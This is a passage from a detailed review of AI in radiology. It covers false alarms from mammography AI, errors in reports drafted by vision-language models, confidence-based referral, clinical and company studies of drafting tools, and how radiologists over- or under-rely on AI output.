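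Mammography programs can have the opposite problem, with accurate marks but misleading scores. Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 cancers and 120 false alarms that both programs had scored in the top 5%. Both programs marked the right place in at least one view for 119 of the 120 cancers. Yet slightly under 90% of all mammograms with such high scores did not show cancer, so a high score is not a diagnosis. The scores are still useful, since radiologists found cancer in only about one in 175 of all the mammograms in the study.

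Most of the false alarms came from calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that are common in healthy breasts. Calcifications alone accounted for 72% of the Lunit program's false alarms and 68% of the other program's, compared with 25% of the cancers. Spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from them, accounted for 29% of the cancers and none of the false alarms. Of the calcifications in the Lunit program's false alarms, 76% were amorphous, meaning small and hazy, compared with 25% of those in the cancers. A program that correctly named these features would give the radiologist more information than the high score does.

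Earlier mammograms made a large difference to the radiologists' judgement. When two radiologists reviewed 60 of the false alarms with an earlier mammogram for comparison, they called 93% of them normal. For the 60 without one, they called 58% normal. In Norway's programme, a case goes to a consensus meeting if either reader rates it anything other than normal. That would send 25 of the 60 women without an earlier mammogram to consensus, compared with 4 of the 60 who had one. An AI that scores only the current images lacks this information.

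These false alarms were probably easier than average to dismiss. Martiniussen and colleagues included only mammograms that both original readers had called normal, and the reviewers knew that none of the women had cancer.

### How a vision-language model writes a draft

A vision-language model combines an image network with a language model. In CXR-LLaVA, the image network divides the X-ray into small squares and converts each into a list of 1,024 numbers. It then processes the squares together through 24 layers, so that the numbers for each square also reflect the rest of the X-ray. A connecting layer converts the result into a form that the language model, Llama 2, can use. Llama 2 then writes the report one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the image, the instruction and the words already written.

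Lee and colleagues first trained the model's image network to separate normal from abnormal films, then to match films with the names of findings. Next, they trained only the connecting layer, using X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on reports and on questions and answers about them.

The draft improves if the model has the information a radiologist would use. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 US hospitals. The model receives the new X-ray, one earlier X-ray, the time between the two, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. A draft appears in the reporting software within seconds, and the radiologist edits it as they would a trainee's draft.

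Radiologists added, deleted or replaced words equal to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray, and 63% for X-rays of other parts of the body. Many of these changes may have been stylistic, so the figures are not error rates.

### Where drafts go wrong

Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, separate omission errors (missed findings) from commission errors (findings the image does not support). Both can result from the way a language model writes. Most chest X-ray reports include a phrase like "no pneumothorax", so the model is likely to write it unless the image network gives a strong signal that a pneumothorax is present. The Northwestern drafts made this error on nine X-rays with a pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. In eight of those cases, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax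 small, suspected or uncertain, and the draft had ruled out a significant one.

Models invent comparisons for a similar reason. Radiologists often write that a shadow is "unchanged", and a model that learns from their reports can repeat the word without having an earlier scan. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found unsupported comparisons in drafts from a new model, though fewer than in drafts from the comparison model. This mistake is dangerous because stability is one of the main reasons for leaving a lung nodule alone.

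In the same work, the researchers tested the cause of errors by giving the model the correct diagnoses, taken from the radiologists' reports. Its drafts became much more accurate and contained fewer invented findings. The main weakness therefore seems to be in recognising disease, which improving the model's writing would not fix.

Many studies score drafts by how closely the wording matches a radiologist's report, which can miss these errors. "Mass in the left lung" and "mass in the right lung" differ by only one word, as do "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". A safer test would have at least two radiologists rate anonymous drafts in random order and keep separate counts of missed findings, unsupported findings, wrong sides, and errors about devices and past surgery.

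Software can do some of the checking. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) tests a language model that compares a report with the scores from an image classifier. This could catch a report that describes clear lungs when the classifier gives a high score for pneumonia. But if the report and the classifier both miss a tumour, there is no mismatch for the model to flag. The test measured consistency between text and scores, not clinical accuracy.

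### General-purpose models

The accuracy of general-purpose chatbots in reading medical images varies widely with the task. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites a study in which ChatGPT-4.0 identified fractures at the top of the shin bone about as reliably as attending physicians. In another study, ChatGPT-4V assessed cystic kidney masses on ultrasound with an AUC of 0.69, similar to a junior reader's 0.72 but well below a senior reader's 0.83.

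Writing a whole report is harder than answering one question about one bone. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists rated draft reports from 1 to 5. ChatGPT 4o's drafts averaged 1.70. The researchers' own model, Janus-Pro-CXR, is small enough to run on a laptop, but after training on chest X-rays its drafts averaged 3.22.

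Training a model for radiology does not guarantee success either. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a 2026 test of six vision-language models on 247 chest X-rays. The best, LLaVA-Rad, was built for radiology and found 27% of the nodules, while the worst found one in 154. The researchers did not adapt the models to the task or compare them with software designed to detect nodules.

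Newer models may do much better, but the published evidence on them is limited. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company document, compares the company's own model with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on one chest X-ray. All three were given the patient's history and identified cancer that had spread to both lungs, but only the company's model also reported a correctly placed catheter. The company chose this single case for its own report, so it illustrates how drafts work but can't support a ranking.

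The choice of cases also affects the results of independent tests. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compares general-purpose models with readers ranging from first-year residents to senior radiologists. It uses difficult cases because, it argues, existing collections contain too many common diseases and make radiology look easier than it is. A model could therefore score poorly on RadLE and still handle an ordinary worklist, or score well on an easy collection and fail to recognise a rare disease.

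### Using a model's confidence to decide what to refer

If a model's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, a department could accept its confident labels and send the rest to a radiologist for a fresh reading. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is in *Answer or Defer?*, using eight freely downloadable vision-language models. They showed each model single slices from brain MRI scans and asked whether each slice contained a tumour or gross abnormality, and how confident the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers.

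On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less for any of the eight models. With a limit of 10%, thresholds accepted Gemma-4-12B's answers on 24.4% of the slices and each other model's answers on at most 2.5%. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results, so performance on new patients would probably be worse.

Gemma's average confidence was 97% when it answered "tumour" and 90.5% when it answered "no tumour", whether the answer was right or wrong. Its confidence therefore depended almost entirely on which answer it gave. Recalibration cannot solve this, because replacing every 97% with 60% might give a more realistic number but would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

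Some poor models looked safe when tested on healthy volunteers. InternVL2.5-8B was right on 95.7% of the volunteers' slices, which meets the 5% error target without referring any to a doctor. On the patients, it detected only 42% of the abnormal slices, which a hospital would not discover by testing the model only on healthy people.

These models are fairly small and were given one slice at a time, while a radiologist looks through the whole scan. The reference standard also counted scars and cavities from treatment as abnormal. Confidence scores from a stronger model may therefore still be useful, but the results rule out trusting the score on the screen without a local test.

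In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) report a more successful version for lung nodules. They asked language models whether a nodule was malignant, then used past cases to convert each stated confidence into a calibrated probability. The language model settled 76.5% of cases, and a specialised image network handled the rest. The combined system had an AUC of 0.92.

The language model worked from descriptions of the nodules rather than the scans. These descriptions were based on radiologists' earlier ratings of each nodule's margins, texture and other features. When the model received simple image statistics instead, its AUC fell to between 0.44 and 0.58, about the level of guessing. The uncertain cases went to another AI, so the study doesn't show how well a radiologist would handle them.

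The referral rule also doesn't account for the unequal harms of missed cancers and unnecessary follow-ups in the 1,000-nodule example. It treats a case as uncertain when the probability of cancer is close to 50%. A nodule with a 10% chance of being malignant can therefore count as confidently benign, even though a department that used the 3% cut-off would want to follow it up.

### Drafts in clinical use

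There is prospective evidence that AI drafts save time, but less evidence that they improve diagnosis. At Northwestern, radiologists used drafts for 11,980 X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024. Their average time per report fell from 189 seconds in earlier work to 160 seconds with the drafts, or 15.5%. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no similar change. Reviewers rated 800 reports without knowing which had involved AI and found no difference in accuracy.

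The study was not randomised, and only a small group of radiologists used the model. Reviewers also often disagreed about the same report, so a modest change in accuracy might not have shown up in their ratings.

The same team tested in shadow mode whether the drafts could identify urgent, unexpected pneumothoraces. Among 97,651 X-rays, the system flagged 24 of the 33 that met the criteria, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With only 33 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 56% and 85%. Even at 85%, the system would miss too many cases for a department to rely on the draft alone.

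Bai and colleagues randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without AI drafts. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients, and a senior radiologist then checked both reports. AI reduced the average time by 18.3%, from 148 to 121 seconds. The average quality score rose from 4.12 to 4.36 out of 5.

Radiologists with AI reported pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, and radiologists without AI reported it in 36.1%. Both groups assessed the same patients, so AI led to about 48 more diagnoses of pneumonia. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior doctors the confidence to report tentative findings as definite. The extra diagnoses are an improvement only if those patients had pneumonia, which the study could not confirm because its reference standard was radiologists' final reports rather than an independent test such as CT.

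The trial also excluded patients with earlier chest X-rays, so the model didn't have to compare new X-rays with earlier ones, which is one of the harder parts of the job and one of the most common sources of invented statements. As at Northwestern, the team that developed the model also tested it, so neither study is fully independent, but they don't rely on figures from a company selling the product.

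Other studies report much larger time savings. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study of chest X-rays, the median time to produce a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and for normal films it fell to 12 seconds. The systematic review of AI and human readers cites a study in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and increased sensitivity for several findings, but the study's corresponding author worked for the developer. Reading times without AI differed greatly between these studies, so they probably did not all measure the same part of the work.

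Much of the saving may come from normal scans. Another study in that review tested AI assistance on 18,680 chest X-rays and found that reading became faster only when the AI found nothing abnormal. A department that has already handed its normal films to AI would not save that time again by introducing drafts. In the Chinese trial, however, junior radiologists still saved about 16% of their time on films with three or more findings.

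AI can draft a report by filling in a standard form instead of writing free text. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 prospective study of bedside X-rays in which AI filled in such a form before the radiologist checked it. The form made reporting more efficient even without AI, and the AI entries improved diagnostic accuracy. A form has a fixed place for each finding, so omissions are easier to see than in a paragraph.

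Huang, Zhu and Ni found 101 peer-reviewed studies of report generation, up to May 2026, and judged none of them to have a low risk of bias. AI drafting didn't always save time. In a brain MRI study, AI assistance reduced reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but having AI draft the report's conclusion increased editing time.

### Company results from late 2026

The largest figures come from companies that sell these systems. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the US practice group Radiology Partners, announced results in November 2026 for vision-language models from its AI lab, Cognita. The company ran them on 237,905 past CT and X-ray examinations to look for 50 conditions. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random sample of the cases flagged by the AI, the original report or both, without knowing which had flagged them.

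The headline result was an average "enhanced detection" of about 40%. This measure counts findings that the AI flagged and the panel confirmed but the original report did not mention. Mosaic does not state the denominator, which is presumably the number of confirmed findings in the original reports, since one result was 109.6%.

This measure leaves out the findings that radiologists caught and the AI missed. Suppose a set of scans contains 140 fractures and the original reports mention 100 of them. The AI finds the other 40, plus 60 of the radiologists' 100. Enhanced detection is 40%, although the AI and the radiologists each found 100 fractures. If the AI had found only 20 of the radiologists' 100, enhanced detection would still be 40%, but the AI would have found 60 fractures and missed 80.

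Enhanced detection does not count false alarms, and the panels did not review scans on which neither the AI nor the radiologist had flagged anything. A radiologist may have seen some of the extra findings and reasonably chosen not to report them. The results suggest that AI and radiologists miss different things, which is a good reason to use both, but they do not show that the AI is the better reader.

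In Mosaic's evaluation, reviewers rated 91.2% of the AI's chest X-ray drafts as free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. For X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, 3.7% of drafts and 6.5% of original reports contained a clinically significant error. The announcement does not break these errors down into missed and invented findings for each condition. A department would need that breakdown before deciding which labels to trust.

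The company also reports that radiologists' efficiency rose by more than 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays. It compared radiologists with their own earlier performance and included only those who had read at least 50 examinations with drafts. Radiologists who disliked the system and soon stopped using it would not be counted.

Aidoc's results concern the finished report, after a radiologist has worked with the draft. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the company's figures from a review of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. The reviewers did not know which radiologists had used the system, called First Read. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in these shares of reports:

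| | Without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

These differences amount to 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. The discrepancy rate is a better measure of clinical value than enhanced detection because it reflects the radiologist's decision to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. The differences are evidence that First Read caused the improvement only if similar radiologists read similar scans in both groups. Aidoc describes the study as preliminary.

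Testing whole reports is difficult because rare errors appear only in very large samples. The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a method in which several language models jointly assess reports from about a million examinations, while radiologists review the important disagreements. The method could reveal failures that a test on a few hundred cases would miss. But Cognita also makes the kind of model the method would assess, so someone without a product to sell should check the method before regulators or hospitals rely on it.

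## Whether a radiologist's confirmation catches AI errors

A radiologist's confirmation protects patients only if the radiologist's errors don't follow the AI's. For missed disease, this formula gives the combined result:

$$\text{team sensitivity}=a\times c+(1-a)\times r$$

Here $a$ is the share of abnormal scans that the AI flags, $c$ is the share of those that the radiologist confirms, and $r$ is the share of the AI's misses that the radiologist still finds.

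In a hypothetical set of 100 abnormal scans, the AI flags 90 and the radiologist confirms 95% of those, or 85.5. If the radiologist also finds 85% of the 10 unflagged scans, the team finds 94 in total. If the lack of a flag makes the radiologist look less carefully and find only 50% of those 10, the total falls to 90.5. The AI alone flags 90, so in that case the radiologist adds almost nothing to sensitivity.

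The radiologist also loses 4.5 scans in this example by rejecting correct flags, which matters more as the AI improves. If the AI flagged 98 of the 100 and the radiologist confirmed 95% of those, the team could find at most 95.1, even if the radiologist caught both of the AI's misses. With an AI that sensitive, the reasons for confirmation are that the radiologist can remove false alarms and use what they know about the patient.

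When AI clears a scan, $r$ is zero because nobody opens it. Everything below therefore concerns scans that a radiologist still reads.

### How far the errors overlap

The 85% in the example is optimistic. A faint cancer is hard for both the AI and the radiologist to see, so their errors can overlap even if the radiologist never looks at the AI's output. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares the two on 454 cancers in women who had already had cancer in the other breast. Radiologists found 54% of the cancers overall but only 21% of those the AI missed. Many of the rest were probably invisible on a mammogram, since doctors found them with ultrasound, MRI or other methods.

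The overlap was smaller in a German screening study. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists and an AI separately read the mammograms of 15,356 women. An average radiologist found about 77% of the cancers that the AI flagged and 65% of those it missed, although the AI missed only 13 cancers.

In two other studies, radiologists could see the AI's output. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each second reader saw the marks left by a first reader, which was an AI for half the cases and another radiologist for the rest. This gave 1,760 paired readings, counting each breast separately.

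*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared trauma X-ray reading at one hospital in November 2023, when radiologists worked without AI, and in February 2024, when they could choose to consult BoneView, a fracture-detection program.

The table fills in the formula for all four studies. Some of the counts come from published percentages.

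| | Radiologist saw the AI's or first reader's marks | Flagged disease that the radiologist reported | Missed disease that the radiologist found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the second breast | No | 205 of 271 (76%) | 38 of 183 (21%) |
| German screening, average reader | No | 79 of 102 (77%) | 8.5 of 13 (65%) |
| Fractures, November | No | 482 of 545 (88%) | 71 of 76 (93%) |
| Fractures, February | Optional | 473 of 530 (89%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
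| Double-reading experiment | Yes | 303 of 316 (96%) | 20 of 52 (38%) |

The fracture figures in the last column are implausibly good, because they imply that radiologists were better at finding fractures the AI missed than fractures it flagged. A more likely explanation is that the one expert who set the reference standard rarely recorded a fracture that both the AI and the report had missed.

In the double-reading experiment, radiologists confirmed almost every cancer that the first reader had marked but found fewer than four in ten of those it hadn't. The gap arises partly because the marks influenced the radiologists and partly because the unmarked cancers were harder to detect. The experiment can't separate these effects, because every second reader saw the mammograms with someone else's marks.

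In PRAIM's live screening, radiologists in the AI group found fewer cancers among the mammograms tagged normal than radiologists in the control group did. If the tag caused the whole difference, it reduced $r$ by more than 40%, about as much as in the invented example, though the small numbers make this estimate uncertain.

### Following the AI when it is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes anchoring as fixing on early information despite later evidence against it. Anchoring is broader than automation bias because a colleague's opinion can cause it as well as an AI's.

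*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

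These figures show that wrong advice can sway even experts, but this probably happens less often in practice. The AI was fictitious, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always change what happens to the woman.

A later experiment used real AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. When using AI, the radiologists had to look at its marks before the original images.

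The three least experienced readers rated the places the AI falsely marked as clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. The three most experienced readers gave a "clearly normal" rating 19 times both with and without AI. But AI also raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Because all the cases contained AI marks, the experiment provides little evidence about how people read when the AI misses an aneurysm.

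There is less evidence on that second error. A 2021 Japanese validation study, *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, reports that a physician correctly identified a lung cancer, then withdrew the finding because the software had not detected it. This single case shows that the error can happen, but it can't establish how often.

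AI can also make readers more confident without making them look at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. One reason they gave for changing a category was that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A radiologist's confidence when signing such a report is therefore weak evidence that they rechecked the image.

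### Overruling the AI when it is right

A radiologist can also rely on the AI too little. In the double-reading experiment, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had marked.

Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist read first. If each group had about half the readings of breasts with cancer, the 13 cancers that the AI marked but radiologists dismissed lowered the AI-first group's sensitivity by about 7 percentage points, more than the 5.5-point difference between the groups. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries. In some cases the AI had also put a false mark on the other breast, which may have made the correct mark less believable.

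The same scepticism helped with false alarms. When first readings were equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error than if a human had. Second readers removed 63% of false marks on large harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

Telling readers whether the marks came from AI or a colleague also helped, with Sossavi and colleagues reporting that the correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. These figures match 60 and 84 corrections out of 440 readings each, so they appear to be shares of all readings rather than of errors. Most corrections removed false alarms, and in 7 of the 13 cases where a reader dismissed a cancer, the reader knew the mark came from AI. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that labelling the source protects against missed cancers. One of the paper's authors works for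 the company that makes the AI.

In the fracture study, access to AI barely changed radiologists' sensitivity, which was 89.1% without it and 89.9% with it. The AI alone reached 93.5% in the second period. Radiologists missed 57 fractures that the AI had flagged, or about one in nine of its correct flags. Because using the AI was optional, they may have overruled it or never opened its output, and each case would need a different remedy.

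The AI's sensitivity rose from 87.8% to 93.5% once it was part of the workflow, probably because the fractures were easier in the second period or the reference standard shifted. Gurabi and colleagues suggest that the AI itself improved, but a radiologist looking at the output can't change what the program detected. Either change makes the before-and-after comparison of radiologists unreliable. The comparison within February is stronger because the AI and the radiologists assessed the same fractures.

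Consensus panels show the same reluctance in live screening. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results from ScreenTrustCAD, where panels discussed every mammogram that either of the two radiologists or the AI had flagged. The last column combines the first two.

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
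|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Panels were about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by AI, yet the AI flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers per 1,000 flags. Panels also seem to have given little weight to the absence of an AI flag. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the panel recalled her more than half the time, and only one in 40 of the women recalled this way had cancer.

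The 22% covers only the women the panels chose to recall. Those they didn't recall may have had very few cancers, so the figure doesn't prove that panels should have recalled many more of the women flagged only by AI. In the German study, the panel recalled 149 of 861 women flagged only by AI, or 17%, and found 10 cancers. That is about 12 per 1,000 flagged, close to the Swedish figure even though the recall rate was almost four times as high. The products and thresholds differed and the counts are small, but the comparison suggests that recalling many more women might find few extra cancers. In GEMINI, senior readers reviewed the AI-only flags and recalled only 4% of the women.

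Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the yield of AI-only recalls in ScreenTrustCAD fell from 22% to 13% when researchers counted only invasive cancers, compared with 3.07% for recalls started by one radiologist. So a large share of the cancers found through AI-only flags were probably in situ, and some of those may never have caused harm. Interval cancers will give a better idea of how many dangerous cancers the panels dismissed.

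Panels also dismiss correct suspicions raised by people. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss study in which the original readings were done without AI, panels had discussed 26.1% of the women who later developed interval cancers. They sent only about half of those women for further tests, which found nothing. A department that blames every dismissed AI flag on distrust of AI would therefore overstate that distrust.

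### Why the same radiologist makes both errors

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, help explain how people can follow an AI both too much and too little. They asked 227 radiologists to assess past chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a 2019 model, agreed with a panel of five experts more closely than 78% of the radiologists did.

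Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their estimates about 18% of the way toward the AI's. Their average accuracy didn't improve, and they took 4% longer. Accuracy rose when the AI's probability of disease was very low and fell when it was in the middle of the range. Accuracy also rose when radiologists had been unsure without the AI, but fell when they had been confident that the patient did not have the disease.

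The researchers found that a model in which radiologists make two mistakes fitted this pattern best. Radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that a suspicious reading is four times as likely in those who have it. One suspicious reading raises the probability of disease to 31%, and a second, independent one raises it to 64%. But if the AI reacted to the same shadow as the radiologist, treating the readings as independent counts the same evidence twice, and the correct figure stays close to 31%.

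Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This is a serious challenge to confirmation as a step in staged delegation. But adopting their division of cases would be premature, because the main results cover two broad groups of findings, the AI is old, and the reference standard was expert opinion rather than proven disease. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved radiologists' accuracy. The same calculations show that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine the AI's reading with their own correctly.

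In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed an earlier part of the evidence from the same experiment, measuring the error of 140 radiologists on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from increasing error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. Years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging, experience with AI and accuracy without AI did not reliably predict who benefited. AI tended to make radiologists' estimates worse when its own predictions were inaccurate.

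This seems to conflict with the mammography and aneurysm experiments, where experience gave some protection against wrong advice. But those experiments measured how readers responded when the AI was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI that was usually helpful. The aneurysm study also had only three readers at each level. Senior radiologists may be harder to mislead, but a department can't assume they will gain more or less from AI overall than junior ones.

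### Reading after most normal scans have gone

When AI clears normal scans, a larger share of those left for the confirming radiologist show cancer. In AITIC, the Spanish trial, radiologists following the AI strategy found about 20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms they opened, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. They recalled about 15% of the women whose mammograms they opened.

A radiologist who kept recalling about one woman in 20 out of habit would therefore miss many cancers. The AITIC radiologists adjusted to the new mix, but they also had AI marks to guide them, so the trial does not show whether they would have adjusted without the marks.

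Radiologists may be more alert when more of the remaining scans show disease. Sossavi and colleagues warn that this could have increased the number of corrections in their experiment, where more than a third of the women had cancer. Their results may therefore be too favourable to apply to a screening programme in which disease is rare.

The remaining scans also contain most of the AI's false alarms. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compares three programs on chest X-rays from health checks. The programs produced between 65 and 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, while the first human readers produced 2. If one person in 1,000 had lung cancer, a radiologist would have to dismiss anywhere from dozens to well over a hundred false marks for each real one. Because dismissing a mark would almost always be right, the radiologist could more easily dismiss the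 real one by mistake.

When the AI clears films, false marks become more concentrated in the films radiologists still open. If it cleared 600 of the 1,000 films and none of those had a mark, false marks would rise from 7–15 per 100 films opened to 16–37. Radiologists could therefore become more alert to disease and more tired of false alarms at the same time.

The work also becomes more tiring. In PRAIM, mammograms tagged normal took radiologists about half as long to read as untagged ones. A session with the same number of mammograms, but none tagged normal, would take roughly a third longer. Departments should probably set sessions by time rather than by number of scans, which reduces the apparent saving from clearing.

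### Remedies and what they cost

The possible remedies differ in which errors they address and how much time they use.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Cost in time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Read before seeing the AI | Missing what the AI did not mark | No saving on that reading; checking the AI adds time |
| Independent parallel reading | Influence in either direction before the panel meets | More panel discussions |
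| Show or act on uncertainty | Following a doubtful AI result | Little for a label; no saving on cases where the AI's result is hidden |
| Planted test cases | Allows a department to measure both errors | About 1% if one scan in 100 is planted |
| Minimum image review | Signing without looking | Anything from very little to the whole saving |

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three orders of reading, in which the AI's result appears after the radiologist has read the scan, during the reading, or beforehand, with the radiologist checking what the AI has marked. MASAI used the first order for the AI's marks. Conti and colleagues explain that radiologists read each mammogram without the marks and then, if there were any, looked again with them. MASAI's results are encouraging, but the trial did not compare different orders.

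Giving an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't prevent people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants answered first, and after they saw the AI's answer their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 for students). On those figures, participants as a group would gain accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time. Agarwal and colleagues included a design in which radiologists always gave an unaided assessment first, and found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

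The extra time it takes to read a scan before seeing the AI's marks is clearer than the benefit. When radiologists saw the AI's aneurysm marks first, their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, or 24%, and a department that required an unaided reading first would lose that saving. But AI doesn't always save time. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found that AI lengthened a senior radiologist's median reading time from 89 to 103 seconds and a junior's from 107 to 122.

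Independent parallel reading has better evidence, at least in screening. In the German study, radiologists could not see the AI's result until the panel met. Adding the AI to two radiologists increased the number of cancers found from 105 to 115, but panel discussions rose by 61%, from 1,403 to 2,264. Nine of the 10 extra cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a type with a relatively good outlook. Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

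This arrangement saves time only if the AI replaces a reader. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that one radiologist plus AI would have found about 110 of the 115 cancers, a difference from double reading that could be due to chance. Compared with double reading, the programme would have needed 15,356 fewer readings but 445 more panel discussions. If three people attended each discussion and each spent five times as long as on an ordinary reading, the discussions would use up 43% of the time saved. An ordinary diagnostic X-ray has only one reader, so parallel reading saves no time there.

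Showing radiologists the AI's uncertainty may not be enough. In the chest X-ray experiment, they saw the AI's probabilities and still did worse when those were in the middle of the range. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Hiding the AI's result when it is uncertain looks more promising than adding a label, but it would give up any time saved on those cases. It also requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, which many models lack.

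A radiology department could run similar experiments during daily work by planting test cases. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read 90 chest X-rays with sham AI results, of which eight were false alarms and four were misses. A department could likewise add a scan with a known cancer and a false "normal" result, then remove it before any report reached a patient's record.

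Four misses per radiologist are too few to measure $r$ for one person. Even with 20, a radiologist who found 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. A department would therefore learn more from pooled results than from ranking individual radiologists. Planting one cancer in every 100 screening mammograms would more than double the number of cancers that radiologists saw, which might make them more alert and inflate the results. Planted cases are still worth the small burden, because ordinary audits rarely reveal what both the AI and the radiologist missed.

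A fixed minimum review time for each image is harder to justify. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI cut the median reading time from 6 seconds to 3 with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. A six-second minimum would have cancelled that saving on a typical case without an obvious benefit. Requiring the radiologist to open every image before signing would add less time, and some readers in the aneurysm study said that radiologists should deliberately check every section of the arteries even with AI. However, software can only record that an image was on the screen, not whether anyone looked at it properly.

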